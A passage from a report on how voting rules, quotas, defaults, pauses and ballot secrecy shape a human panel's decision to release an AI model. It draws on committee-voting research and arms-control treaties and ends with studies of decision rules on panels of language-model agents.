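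### Voting now or waiting for more evidence

So far, this report has assumed that the panel votes once, on evidence it already has. In *Deliberating Collective Decisions* (2018), Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues model a committee that can keep gathering evidence. At each date, every member votes for one of the two options or votes to continue, and the process stops when enough members vote for the same option. All members see the same evidence, but they differ in how much they value each outcome and in how patient they are.

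To see what the quota does, suppose the nine can keep testing the model past Friday. It stays in the laboratory during the tests, so they now choose between releasing it, shelving it and continuing to test. They initially put the chance that it is safe at 80 per cent. Each member will vote to release if that chance rises to one threshold and to shelve if it falls to another. From least to most patient, the members' release thresholds are 85, 90, 92, 94, 95, 96, 97, 98 and 99 per cent, and their shelving thresholds are 75, 70, 65, 60, 55, 50, 45, 40 and 20 per cent. If the same quota applies to both decisions and evidence arrives at a steady rate, the results are as follows.

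| Quota | Panel releases at | Panel shelves at | Safe models released | Unsafe models released | Average testing time (simple majority = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 55% | 74% | 16% | 1 |
| 6 | 96% | 50% | 78% | 13% | 1.3 |
| 7 | 97% | 45% | 82% | 10% | 1.7 |
| 9 | 99% | 20% | 94% | 4% | 3.4 |

With a quota of five, for instance, 62.5 per cent of models reach 95 per cent first and the rest fall to 55 per cent, because only that split averages out to the 80 per cent the panel started with. Of the models the panel releases, 5 per cent are unsafe. These unsafe releases make up about 3 per cent of all models, or 16 per cent of the unsafe ones.

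In the single votes considered earlier, a higher quota for release prevented some bad releases but held back more safe models. Here, a higher quota makes both errors rarer, but the panel takes longer to decide. This fits the finding by Chan and colleagues that rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions. Both errors become rarer only if useful evidence is still to come and the higher quota applies to shelving as well as to release.

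The table also assumes that members stick to the cutoffs they would choose alone. In the model they adjust to each other, and under majority rule this can give an impatient member a great deal of influence. Chan and Suen (2012) explain why in *Does Majority Rule Produce Hasty Decisions?*, one of two papers that became the 2018 article. Suppose four members lean towards release, four lean towards shelving, and the ninth just wants a decision today. The other eight would all like more tests. But with a quota of five, either side can win immediately if the ninth joins it, and he will join whichever side the evidence favours. Each side knows that one unfavourable test result could lose it his vote, so it has a reason to vote while it can still win. Chan and Suen prove that a single member who is impatient enough can make a majority-rule group decide almost at once in this way.

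With a quota of six, the ninth member's vote is no longer enough for either side to win. Each side would also need a vote from the other side, where nobody is in a hurry. A single very patient member can hold up the decision only if the quota is nine. A quota of six, seven or eight therefore protects the panel from any one member who is very impatient or very patient.

According to Chan and Suen, a supermajority rule tends to produce too much deliberation, and most members will prefer majority rule if they differ only in patience or only in which option they favour. Extra deliberation is also riskier if the public is already using the model, because each further week of testing is another week of exposure to any problems the tests are meant to detect.

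Chan and colleagues also find that a balanced committee would unanimously prefer letting a moderate chair decide when to stop over using a rule such as unanimity. The chair in the map experiment was the least moderate member of the group. A panel that wants to give its chair this power should therefore choose someone near the middle, and it may have to choose again when a question divides the members differently.

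### Experiments with groups that pay for time

Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues (2022), in *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition*, tested these ideas with 254 participants. In each round, a computer randomly chose which of two answers was correct, then displayed a changing probability for each. Participants could guess at any moment or keep watching. A correct guess earned two dollars, and watching cost 40 cents a minute. Some participants worked alone. Others worked in groups of three, which guessed either when two members agreed or when all three did. All members of a group received the same payment. Each participant played 30 rounds.

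Groups using majority rule stopped after 23 seconds at 73 per cent certainty, while groups using unanimity took 47 seconds and reached 82 per cent. People working alone took 34 seconds and reached 77 per cent. In theory the voting rule should have made no difference, since the members of a group had the same evidence and the same interests. They should all have waited for 81 per cent certainty, which would have taken 39 seconds on average.

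To find out why, the researchers formed imaginary groups from the people who had worked alone. Unanimous groups behaved like these imaginary ones, so they were slower only because they had to wait for their most demanding member. Majority groups were hastier than the imaginary ones. Reshidi and colleagues suggest that people wanted a say in the decision and rushed to vote before two others could settle it without them, which could happen even if no one was especially impatient.

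Participants also accepted less certainty the longer they waited, so slow decisions tended to be less accurate than quick ones. Some held off at 80 per cent certainty early in a round and later guessed at close to 50 per cent. An overseer may relax her standards in a similar way after two days of argument, which is a reason to have members write down in advance how sure they need to be.

In another version, participants chose at the start of the round how long to watch. The best choice was 30 seconds, but majority groups waited for 36 and reached 74 per cent certainty, slightly more than when they could stop at any time. Participants lost more from the extra waiting than they gained from the small improvement in accuracy. But the researchers point out that waiting longer could be worthwhile when a decision affects a large population and the effort of gathering information hardly matters by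 comparison. For the same reason, a minimum discussion period could help a panel that decides by majority.

*Sequential Sampling by Individuals and Groups* (2025), the published version of the study, concludes that groups that could stop at any time did best under unanimity. The advantage was modest because the longer wait used up most of what the extra accuracy earned. The average times and certainties imply that a round was worth about $1.33 to each member under unanimity and $1.31 under majority rule. Members of these groups could disagree only about when to stop. On the overseers' panel, a unanimity rule would let a member with different values block a decision no matter how much evidence came in.

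Groups can also be slow to decide under majority rule. *Voting Rules in Sequential Search by Committees* reports experiments in which three people examined options one at a time and voted on when to stop. Under majority rule, committees whose members had unrelated tastes searched for longer than theory predicted. They were looking for an option that enough members liked, whereas Reshidi's groups were gathering evidence about two fixed answers. A panel that is still comparing possible restrictions may therefore take too long, while one that has narrowed the choice to release or pause may decide too quickly.

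### How often the default decides

With the panel split five to four, the model stays in the laboratory if the charter requires six votes to deploy, but is released if the charter requires six votes to pause. The two rules give the same result only when at least six members agree.

The choice of default matters more as the quota rises. If the nine vote independently and each is right 70 per cent of the time, they split five to four, one way or the other, in about a quarter of cases. With a quota of seven, the default also decides six-to-three splits, so the two charters give opposite results in 53 per cent of cases. With a unanimity rule, that rises to 96 per cent.

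If the quota is a share of all members, anyone who abstains or misses the meeting in effect supports the default. When the charter blocks a release by default, a member who doesn't want to offend the developer can help block it by staying home. The same absence would help approve the release if the charter allowed it by default.

### Bargaining in the shadow of the default

The default matters even when it never comes into force, because members compare every proposal with it. In an example Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed in 1978, an official who wants the largest possible budget proposes a figure that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, a default budget applies. When the default is far below what voters want, they will accept a budget far above what they want, because the default would be even worse for them.

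Suppose the developer has the same power over the panel. It proposes how many more months of testing to do before release, and the panel can only say yes or no. The members' ideal figures are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 12 months. Each member prefers whichever of two figures is closer to her ideal, and accepts the proposal if they are equally close. The developer wants as little testing as possible, and the table shows the least it can get.

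| Testing required if the panel says no | With a quota of five | With a quota of six |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 6 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| 8 months | 0 months | 2 months |
| 12 months | 0 months | 0 months |

The fifth member, who wants four months, would rather have two than anything over six. If the default is a full year, she will accept a release with no further testing. The strictest default in the table therefore leads to an immediate release, while a four-month default would have given the panel four months of testing. If somebody else writes the proposals, overseers who insist on the strictest default may get less caution than they would with a milder one.

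This power depends on the panel being unable to make a counter-offer. If any member could amend the proposal, four months would beat every other figure in a majority vote. People may also refuse a bad offer out of anger, as the group in the map experiment did, but a charter should not rely on that. It is safer to let members propose amendments and to leave time for a second proposal if they reject the first.

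### Two arms-control treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, limits how long the search for consensus can delay a vote. Under Article VIII, the conference of all member states should decide matters of substance by consensus as far as possible. If the states can't reach consensus when an issue comes up for decision, the chair must put off the vote for 24 hours, try to bring them to agreement in that time, and report back. If that fails, the conference decides by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting.

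The Convention handles suspected cheating differently. Under Article IX, one member state can request a challenge inspection of another. The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three quarters of all Executive Council members (31 of 41) vote against it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Neither the requesting state nor the accused state may vote. The rule resembles the silence procedure that an EU panel of AI experts uses, in which a proposal passes by default, but on that panel a single objection made in time is enough to block it.

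The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996 but not in force, has the opposite default. Under Article IV, its Executive Council has 96 hours to decide on a request for an on-site inspection, which goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members vote in favour. A chemical weapons inspection would therefore go ahead with 23 votes for and 18 against, while a nuclear test inspection would be refused even with 28 for and 23 against. A member that abstains makes an inspection more likely under the chemical weapons treaty and less likely under the test-ban treaty.

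Under the nuclear treaty, the default reverses once an inspection has begun. The inspectors send the council a progress report within 25 days of the inspection's approval, and they may then continue unless a majority of all council members votes within 72 hours to stop them. Opponents now need 26 members to vote against the inspection, whereas 22 withholding their support would have been enough to block it at the start.

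AI overseers could use defaults in the same way, with a different one for each step. The cautious defaults would be to keep a model in the laboratory when overseers cannot agree on releasing it, and to let an investigation go ahead when they cannot agree on whether to hold it. Looking into a false alarm usually does less harm than missing a real danger, although it may expose a developer's trade secrets. The treaties offer little evidence of how well such rules work in practice. No state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, and the nuclear treaty's council does not yet exist. A voting rule that makes inspections easy to approve may not help much if governments are afraid to make an accusation.

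### Whether a cautious default rewards delay

If the AI model stays in the laboratory until the panel approves it, members who want a pause can get one by preventing a decision. They can ask for another report, question every figure in it and let the Friday deadline pass. This objection is serious, and in Anesi and Safronov's model such delay can happen even when the evidence is good.

In one model, a committee discusses a reform for a limited number of rounds, and the existing policy continues if it never holds a final vote. Every member loses something in each round, but a round may also produce proof that the reform is good. Some members prefer the existing policy even to a good reform. If proof arrives and the committee needs their votes to close the debate, they may keep it open until time runs out. Everyone would be better off keeping the existing policy at once than reaching the same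 result after more rounds. But the members who now know that the reform is good would support it in a final vote, so its opponents can't risk closing the debate.

Opponents may also stall before any proof arrives, because a lack of news is evidence too. Suppose a safe model has a 30 per cent chance each week of passing a decisive test, and an unsafe one never passes. After four weeks without a pass, the odds that the model is safe fall from 4 to 1 to about even. Members who want a pause can reasonably hope that waiting will persuade some of the others. This delay is harder to condemn, since the panel does learn something from it.

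Much of the problem comes from letting a proposal fail automatically when the deadline passes, and a charter can have a cautious default without doing that. If the panel must vote at noon on Friday, the doubters can still defeat the release with four votes out of nine, as a quota of six is meant to allow, but they can't defeat it by prolonging the discussion. Anesi and Safronov also find that obstruction is less likely when more combinations of members can end the debate, even if opponents can still block an early vote. But they find that some changes intended to shorten deliberation can lengthen it.

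A permissive default also rewards the developer for delay. If the model will be released on Friday unless the panel stops it, the developer gains by handing over the test records late on Thursday. I think this is a greater danger than delay by cautious members, because the developer controls most of the evidence. A cautious default gives the developer a reason to supply that evidence quickly, but it gives cautious members no reason to hurry, so a charter with this default should require the panel to vote within a set time after the records arrive.

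### Pauses that lapse

A panel can also limit delay by making its pauses short. Suppose the charter allows any four members to impose a two-week pause, which lapses unless five vote to renew it. On Friday the four doubters pause the release. They have two weeks to find evidence that persuades one more colleague, and if they don't, the release goes ahead.

Such a pause can make sense even for members who would otherwise vote for release. At a loss ratio of 5, the earlier quota calculation supports release on a five-to-four vote, with a 9.7 per cent chance that the model is unsafe. The expected loss from releasing it now is 0.097 × 5, or about 0.48. If the loss from pausing a safe model for a year counts as 1, the loss from pausing it for two weeks is about 0.04. Multiplying by the chance that the model is safe gives an expected loss of about 0.035. The pause is therefore worthwhile if the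 extra tests would catch more than about 7 per cent of unsafe models (0.035/0.48), ignoring false alarms.

A pause is useful because of the tests run during it, so a second pause with nothing left to test would only add delay. And because the developer may proceed by default once the pause runs out, it can again gain by withholding records. The charter should stop counting down the pause until the developer has supplied what the panel asked for. It should also prevent the same four members from imposing a new pause on the day the old one ends.

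### Ties and the chair's vote

A nine-member panel can tie on a choice between two options only if someone is absent or abstains. If one member is ill and the others split four to four, a proposal to release fails under a charter that requires five or six votes, and the default applies. The panel needs a tie-breaker only if it decides by a majority of those voting and has no default for a tie.

Many committees let the chair break ties. If the chair votes only when the other eight members are evenly split, she has as much influence as an ordinary ninth member, whose vote also matters under majority rule only when the rest are tied. But if she has already voted as one of the eight, a casting vote gives her a second vote, and her side wins even though four people voted each way. It would be odd for a panel that insists on equal votes to give one member two votes on its closest decisions.

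A convention can restrict how the chair uses a casting vote. The Speaker of Britain's House of Commons, who votes only to break ties, traditionally votes for further debate where possible, and otherwise against any change that lacks a majority. Under the same convention, the chair of the nine would vote for more discussion if time allowed, and otherwise for leaving things as they are. This is cautious when a model is still in the laboratory, but it would keep a model already in public use running. A panel that wants its tie-breaker to favour safety should therefore require the chair to vote for the safer option instead of the status quo.

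### Decisions that remain open to challenge

In *What Deliberative Democracy Means* (2004), the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argued that a decision should bind people for some time but remain open to challenge later. They reasoned that later evidence may reveal mistakes, and that people who lose a vote will accept the result more readily if they have a chance to reverse it.

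One of their examples is a state commission in Oregon that ranked medical treatments for publicly funded health care in the early 1990s, mainly by cost and benefit. It ranked capping a tooth well above removing an appendix. After a public outcry, the commission held community meetings and revised the list. The legislature also found more money for the programme once its members saw which treatments they would have to cut. Reopening the decision improved it, but the legislature still needed a majority vote to settle the remaining disagreements.

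Gutmann and Thompson don't say how long a decision should stand, but a panel can't settle anything if it reopens every decision after a week. A workable charter might let three members reopen a release decision at any time if they have new evidence, but make them wait six months if they only want to repeat an old argument. It would matter who judges whether the evidence is new, because a majority vote would let the five members who won the original vote refuse to hear the other four.

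Their main example is the American decision to invade Iraq in 2003, which nobody could undo. Critics who kept arguing could only hope to influence what the government did next. The panel can avoid some irreversible decisions by approving a release in stages. It might give 200 users access for 30 days through the developer's own computers, with a permission that lapses unless six members vote to renew it. The four doubters would not have to reopen the decision, because the developer would have to win another vote, with a month of real use to show them.

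## How the voting rule changes the discussion before it

Members usually know the voting rule before they start to talk. Under a low quota, a majority can stop listening early, whereas under a unanimity rule a single doubter can make the other eight stay and answer her. The rule can also change how people vote. Most of the calculations so far assume that a member votes for release when her own evidence points towards safety and against it otherwise, but a member who considers when her vote would decide the outcome may have a reason to vote differently.

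### Why a doubter might vote yes

Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer explained the reason in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), a paper about juries that must be unanimous to convict. Their argument also applies to a panel that must be unanimous to release a model. Suppose the nine members vote without talking, each has private evidence that is right 70 per cent of the time, and one member's evidence suggests that the model is unsafe.

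1. Her vote changes the result only if the other eight all vote for release. If even one of them votes against, the model stays in the laboratory whatever she does.
2. She should therefore ask what she would believe if all eight had voted for release. If they vote honestly and the prior odds are again 4 to 1, the odds of safety are about 1,500 to 1, as in the earlier case of a lone veto.
3. At a loss ratio of 20, odds of 20 to 1 are enough. She votes for release despite her doubt.
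4. The other doubters can reason in the same way. But if they all voted for release, the eight votes would tell her nothing about the evidence, and she should go back to relying on her own.
5. The only stable pattern in which all members behave alike and their evidence still matters lies in between. Doubters vote for release just often enough that a doubter expects to do equally well with either vote.

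If a doubter votes for release with probability s, each member votes for release with probability 0.7 + 0.3s when the model is safe and 0.3 + 0.7s when it is unsafe. A doubter is then indifferent when

4 × (3/7) × ((0.7 + 0.3s)/(0.3 + 0.7s))^8 = 20

which makes s about 0.45. If everyone voted honestly, the unanimity rule would release one unsafe model in 50,000. With doubters voting for release 45 per cent of the time, it releases one in 80, and it still holds back 80 per cent of the safe ones.

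Adding members would not help, because each doubter would have more colleagues to rely on. Even a very large panel would release about 1.4 per cent of unsafe models and hold back 84 per cent of safe ones. Feddersen and Pesendorfer proved that under unanimity the chance of convicting an innocent person does not fall to zero as the jury grows. If the required share of votes is instead any fixed fraction short of unanimity, the chances of convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty both fall to zero.

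They also found cases in which unanimity convicts more innocent people than a lower quota does. The panel is not one of them, since a quota of six releases 2.5 per cent of unsafe models, about twice as many as unanimity does. In this example, unanimity does most of its harm by holding back safe models.

A member can apply the same reasoning to the other quotas. The table gives the odds of safety when her vote decides the result, assuming the others vote honestly.

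| Quota | How the other eight have voted | Odds if her evidence favours release | Odds if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 for, 4 against | 9.3 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 6 | 5 for, 3 against | 51 to 1 | 9.3 to 1 |
| 7 | 6 for, 2 against | 277 to 1 | 51 to 1 |
| 9 | 8 for | 8,201 to 1 | 1,506 to 1 |

If she needs odds of 20 to 1, her vote should depend on her own evidence only when the quota is six. With a quota of five, she has a reason to vote against release even when her evidence favours it, and with seven or nine, she has a reason to vote for release even when her evidence does not favour it. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed in 1996 that honest voting is generally rational only under the quota that is best for the group. A panel that chooses this quota therefore also removes the reason to vote against one's own evidence, provided that its members share a loss ratio. A member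 who sets the ratio at 5 would still vote for release against her own evidence under a quota of six.

Few overseers will work through this arithmetic before a vote, but one who has doubts makes the same argument informally when she tells herself that eight colleagues can't all be wrong. Several of those colleagues may have doubts too, and may be counting her among the people who can't all be wrong.

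### Members who can talk first

If all nine members have the same loss ratio, discussion should solve the problem. Each member reports what her evidence shows, and if at least six have evidence for release, all nine vote for it. Nobody gains by lying because they all want the same decision, so the quota makes no difference. Peter Coughlan defended unanimous juries along these lines in 2000.

Dino Gerardi and Leeat Yariv showed in *Deliberative Voting* (2007) that different quotas can allow the same results even when members want different things. Suppose that after the discussion everyone expects the panel to release the model, and all nine members vote for release, including those who would rather not. Under any quota from two to eight, one member voting differently wouldn't change the result, so she has no reason to. The same holds if everyone expects a pause and votes for it. Members can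 therefore reach the same results in this way under any of these quotas. A unanimity rule allows fewer results, because one member can block an agreed release.

The theorem shows which results are possible, but a real panel may never reach most of them. It relies on members voting for something they oppose because they think their vote cannot change the result. If the four doubters vote as they wish, the result depends on the quota again. They could also agree to vote together, a case the theorem does not cover.

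In *Deliberation and Voting Rules*, Austen-Smith and Feddersen examine how requiring a unanimous vote affects the discussion before it. Three people choose between keeping the status quo and changing it. For AI overseers, the status quo could be a pause and the change a release. Each person leans towards one option for personal reasons the others don't know, but also cares which option is better for everyone. Only some have evidence about which is better. At the same time, all three make statements they can't prove, and then they vote.

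Under majority rule, all three members can tell the truth if their private interests matter little enough to them. For example, if each member has a 60 per cent chance of holding evidence, and that evidence is right 70 per cent of the time, then by the paper's formula they can give private interests up to about 15 per cent of the weight in their decision and still tell the truth. The members most tempted to mislead are those with no evidence. One who leans towards release, for instance, can claim to have seen good test results. Admitting a bias doesn't earn a speaker more trust, since a member with no evidence could make the same admission.

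When release requires unanimity, fully truthful discussion is impossible in this model, even if members care very little about their private interests. A member who leans towards release risks nothing by arguing for it whatever her evidence shows, because she can still veto it if the others convince her that the AI is dangerous. Her colleagues know this and discount every argument for release, including honest ones. Members who lean towards a pause can safely be candid, but when one of them has evidence that the AI is safe, his colleagues can't distinguish him from a member who would argue for release regardless of the evidence.

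Discussion can do harm when release requires all three votes. In one of the paper's examples, one member has evidence for release, and the other two have none and lean towards a pause. Without discussion, all three vote for release. Each member without evidence reasons that her vote matters only if both colleagues favour release, perhaps because both have evidence for it. Discussion reveals that at most one of them does, and that he may only be an advocate, so the two block a release that all three would have supported if they had known exactly what evidence existed. The paper finds that under majority rule, discussion almost never adds mistakes about the common good, given some assumptions about how members respond to each other.

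The impossibility result depends on members making claims that nobody can check. Overseers can often show the test results, and a member who says the tests went well but won't show them gives the others a reason to doubt him. A panel with a unanimity rule should therefore require documents, because in this model relying on members' word could harm it more than panels with other voting rules.

### Juries and laboratory groups

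For *Inside the Jury* (1983), Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington showed a filmed murder trial to 69 mock juries of 12 people, drawn from real jury pools in Massachusetts, and let them deliberate for as long as they liked. A third of the juries needed all 12 votes for a verdict, and they deliberated for an average of about 138 minutes. The third that needed ten votes averaged about 103 minutes, and the third that needed eight averaged about 75.

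The quota affected the discussion more than the verdicts. Juries that needed only eight votes tended to take a ballot early and argue about verdicts, and members of small factions spoke less. Juries that had to be unanimous went through the evidence more thoroughly, and some of them corrected mistakes about the facts or the law after eight members had agreed. This is good evidence that a high quota makes people listen to a minority. But all 12 jurors had watched the same film, so none had private information, and the experiment could not show whether a high quota makes people hide what they know.

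In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey asked groups of three or six people to guess whether a jar was red or blue. Each member privately saw one ball drawn from the jar, and the ball matched the jar's colour 70 per cent of the time. The group then voted, under either majority rule or a rule that required unanimity to choose one of the colours. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model predicts that under the unanimity rule, 31 per cent of people in groups of three and 65 per cent in groups of six will vote for that colour after seeing a ball of the other colour. In the experiment, about 36 and 48 per cent did.

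People therefore do vote against their own evidence, but the predicted harm to the group did not appear. Under unanimity, groups made fewer mistakes equivalent to convicting an innocent person than they did under majority rule. Many members of six-person groups voted honestly when, according to the theory, they should have voted strategically, which made a unanimous mistake less likely. In some sessions the groups held a non-binding poll first, and most members used it to report honestly what they had seen.

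Jacob Goeree and Yariv allowed a real conversation in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011). Groups of nine faced a similar choice between jars under simple majority, a two-thirds rule or unanimity. In some groups all members wanted the group to choose the correct colour, while in others some members earned more from one colour, whichever was correct. When members couldn't communicate, the three rules produced clearly different results, roughly as theory predicts. When they could exchange messages freely before voting, the differences shrank and the groups did better under every rule. Participants mostly told the whole group what they had seen, even when their interests conflicted.

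The participants were more honest than the theory predicts, but members of a panel may not be. The participants were playing for small sums, and "I saw a red ball" is easy to report. An overseer whose employer stands to gain from a release has more reason to give a slanted account, and a complicated test report makes it easier for her to do so without lying. Still, the results suggest that a panel should worry less about the exact quota and more about whether its members share what they know.

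### Voting in turn, at once or in secret

Members can also learn from each other during the vote. Suppose the nine announce their votes one after another. Safe and unsafe are equally likely at the outset, both kinds of error are equally bad, and each member's evidence is right 70 per cent of the time. If the first two vote for release, the odds of safety are 5.4 to 1. Even if the third member's evidence points the other way, the odds fall only to 2.3 to 1, so she votes for release as well. Everyone after her is in the same position, so the panel votes nine to nothing on the evidence of two people. If members behave this way, and trust their own evidence when it exactly offsets the earlier votes, the majority is right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent when they all vote at once.

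Eddie Dekel and Michele Piccione pointed out in 2000 that fully strategic voters who vote in turn need not follow earlier votes. A member who considers only the case in which her vote decides the result already takes the other votes into account, so a way of voting that is stable when members vote at the same time can also be stable when they vote in turn. But this reasoning requires a lot of calculation, and it does not remove the ordinary pressure not to contradict a senior colleague who has just spoken.

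The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) changed its voting procedure because of such worries. Its advisory committees are panels of outside experts who vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, although the agency does not have to follow their advice. Philippe Urfalino and Pascaline Costa describe the change in *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (2015). Members used to vote aloud in turn around the table. Since 2007 they have voted simultaneously, so their votes are secret while they cast them. Immediately afterwards, the agency makes each member's vote public by name, and members explain their choices.

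This suits an AI panel that worries mainly about members copying each other, but it doesn't protect a member from pressure outside the panel. If the developer can end an overseer's research funding, she may vote for release simply because her name will appear beside her vote. A permanently secret ballot would protect her, and it would also make bribery harder, since a member who sold her vote could not prove how she had cast it. But then nobody could check whether members with ties to the developer always vote in its favor.

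Publicity can also affect the discussion. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in 2008 that members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman after they learned that the Fed would publish transcripts of their meetings. A panel could keep its discussion private, vote simultaneously, and then publish the votes with each member's reasons. If members have good grounds to fear retaliation, the panel could publish only the totals and the reasons, and have an independent auditor check for conflicts of interest.

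### Lotteries that reward compromise

A side that can get its way through the default or with its own votes has little reason to compromise. Some theorists therefore propose a lottery as the fallback, because it gives neither side everything.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) uses a lottery to settle votes. It compares a person who is unsure which moral theory is right to a parliament, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is. The delegates bargain and then vote under "proportional chances voting", in which each motion's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If a theory has 40 per cent of the delegates, the majority cannot ignore them, because they have a 40 per cent chance of winning. In an earlier version by Bostrom, the delegates act as though there will be a lottery, but the motion with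 the most votes wins. That may work for imaginary delegates, but real overseers would soon notice that the lottery never takes place.

Jobst Heitzig and Forest Simmons designed a similar rule for real groups in *Some Chance for Consensus* (2012). Each member names her favourite option and an option she would accept as a consensus. If all members name the same consensus option, it wins. Otherwise the group draws one ballot at random and adopts the favourite on it. Members have no reason to misstate their favourites, because a favourite counts only if the group draws its ballot, and then it decides the result.

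Suppose the panel can deploy the model, pause it, or restrict it to 200 vetted users, and the members value the options as follows on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Members | Deploy | Restrict | Pause | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 56 |
| 4 | 0 | 60 | 100 | 44 |

The lottery would deploy the model with probability 5/9 and pause it with probability 4/9. All nine prefer restriction to that gamble, so they can all name restriction as the consensus, and nobody gains by backing out. The five would deploy the model without compromising under simple majority, while the four would hold out for a pause under a unanimity rule with a pause as the default. The method still needs a compromise that both sides prefer to the lottery, which restriction would not be if the four valued it at only 40.

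Most people will find it reckless to let chance decide whether a dangerous system is released, and the expected losses support that view. After a five-to-four vote for release, the chance that the model is unsafe is still 9.7 per cent on the earlier assumptions. At a loss ratio of 20, the expected loss is 1.94 from deploying, 0.90 from pausing and 1.48 from the lottery. A single stubborn member can cause a worse result. If eight members want a pause and one wants to deploy, the model is almost 99 per cent likely to be unsafe, but that one member can preserve an 11 per cent chance of release by refusing every consensus.

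Supporters can reply that the lottery is meant to encourage agreement and would seldom be held, but it encourages agreement only if members believe the panel would hold it. The panel could keep most of the benefit by allowing the draw only between options that meet its safety threshold. If it has ruled out full deployment, for example, it could draw lots between releasing to 50 users and releasing to 500, with 200 as the likely compromise. A lottery also makes more sense for a conflict of interests or values than for a disagreement about facts, where it ignores evidence that a vote would use.

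### Panels of AI models

Researchers have begun to compare decision rules on panels made up entirely of AI models, which can answer the same questions under each rule. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) ran discussions among three copies of either a small or a large version of Llama 3, Meta's 2024 language model, with each copy playing a different expert.

Three of the seven rules required consensus. The copies spoke in turn, each said whether it agreed with the previous answer, and the discussion stopped when more than half, more than two thirds or all of them agreed, depending on the rule. Under the other four rules, each copy wrote a final answer after three rounds of discussion, and the panel then voted on the answers. These rules had each copy vote for one answer, rank them all, divide 25 points among them or approve as many as it liked. The table gives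 average scores out of 100 and omits approval voting, which often failed to produce a winner.

| Test | Small model: voting | Small model: consensus | Large model: voting | Large model: consensus | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 | 75.5 |
| Harder general knowledge | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 | 60.8 |
| Specialist science | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 | 45.9 |
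| Reading comprehension | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 | 68.0 |
| Multi-step questions | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 78.2 |
| Murder mysteries | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 | 66.8 |

From the small model's results, Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that consensus suits questions of knowledge (the first three rows), where it leads by an average of 2.8 points, and that voting suits questions of reasoning (the last three), where it leads by an average of 13.2. The evidence for the second conclusion comes almost entirely from two tests, the murder mysteries and reading comprehension. Voting's lead on the murder mysteries disappears with the large model, which had no trouble following the instructions under the consensus rules, as the small model did. Its lead in reading comprehension persists. With the large model, a single copy reasoning step by step beat both the consensus average and the voting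 average on four of the six tests.

*Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024), a master's thesis, reports the same experiments in more detail, so it is not independent support. It also includes a seventh test, of hard mathematics, which does not fit the pattern. The thesis classes mathematics as a reasoning task, yet panels of the large model scored 12.0 when they voted and 23.2 when they sought consensus. A single copy of the model scored 26.7.

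The reading test produced the result most relevant to safety. Some of its questions can't be answered from the accompanying text, and the correct response is to say so. Consensus did better than voting on these questions, and stricter consensus rules did better still. Kaesberg suggests that the questions are written to mislead, so one copy accepts a false answer and then persuades others to vote for it, whereas a consensus rule requires several copies in a row to accept it.

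Overseers face a similar problem when they must admit that the tests don't settle whether a model is safe. But the consensus panels did much worse on the questions that had answers. Perhaps they were more willing to say that a question had no answer. If so, they made fewer errors of one kind but more of the other, as a panel does when it requires more votes to release a model.

### When the rounds run out

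In these experiments, a tied vote led to another round of discussion and another vote. If the vote was still tied after the fifth round, the panel adopted the answer of the copy that spoke first. This fallback mattered little under most voting rules. Under approval voting, however, the copies tended to approve almost everything, and 59 per cent of discussions on the general-knowledge test were still going in the fifth round, so the first speaker in effect held a casting vote. The other copies also tended to refine the first answer they heard instead of proposing their own, which gave the first speaker considerable influence even without a tie.

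Pokharel, Dantu and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Unanimous Consensus Through Multi-Agent Deliberation*, had AI models discuss a problem until all of them agreed, and stored the discussion in a blockchain, a shared record that participants can check. If the models did not agree in time, the system stored an empty entry and deferred the matter. Deferring is cautious when overseers are deciding whether to release a model, but not when they are deciding whether to withdraw a dangerous one, because that model stays in use in the meantime.

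In *Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems*, Qiu and Gill (2026) measured how often the fallback decides. Four AI tutors with different priorities, such as correcting errors or keeping a student motivated, each proposed a reply to a student. They criticised one another's proposals without knowing who had written them, revised their own and voted. After a tie, they discussed and voted again. If the tie persisted, a fixed order of priority among the tutors settled it. The study compared voting rules across 1,200 simulated lessons, a fifth of which used a single tutor for comparison.

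| Voting rule | Leading proposal changed after discussion | Votes that needed a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 70% | 10% |
| Ranking | 59% | 5% |
| Dividing 25 points | 56% | 3% |
| Approval | 64% | 14% |

Qiu and Gill take the first column as evidence that discussion shapes the decision. It may, but with four proposals, the leader would change 75 per cent of the time even if both votes were random. The tutors did not vote twice on unchanged proposals, so the study can't separate the effect of discussion from votes that would have changed anyway. The second column is more useful. Approval voting seemed to share wins more evenly among the tutors than dividing points did, but some of those wins came from the fixed order rather than the votes. Any panel, human or AI, could publish how often its fallback decides, so that outsiders can see who actually makes the decisions.

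The students and the judge that graded them were also AI models. The students' scores differed little between voting rules, and Qiu and Gill call those comparisons descriptive.

### Whether discussion adds anything to the vote

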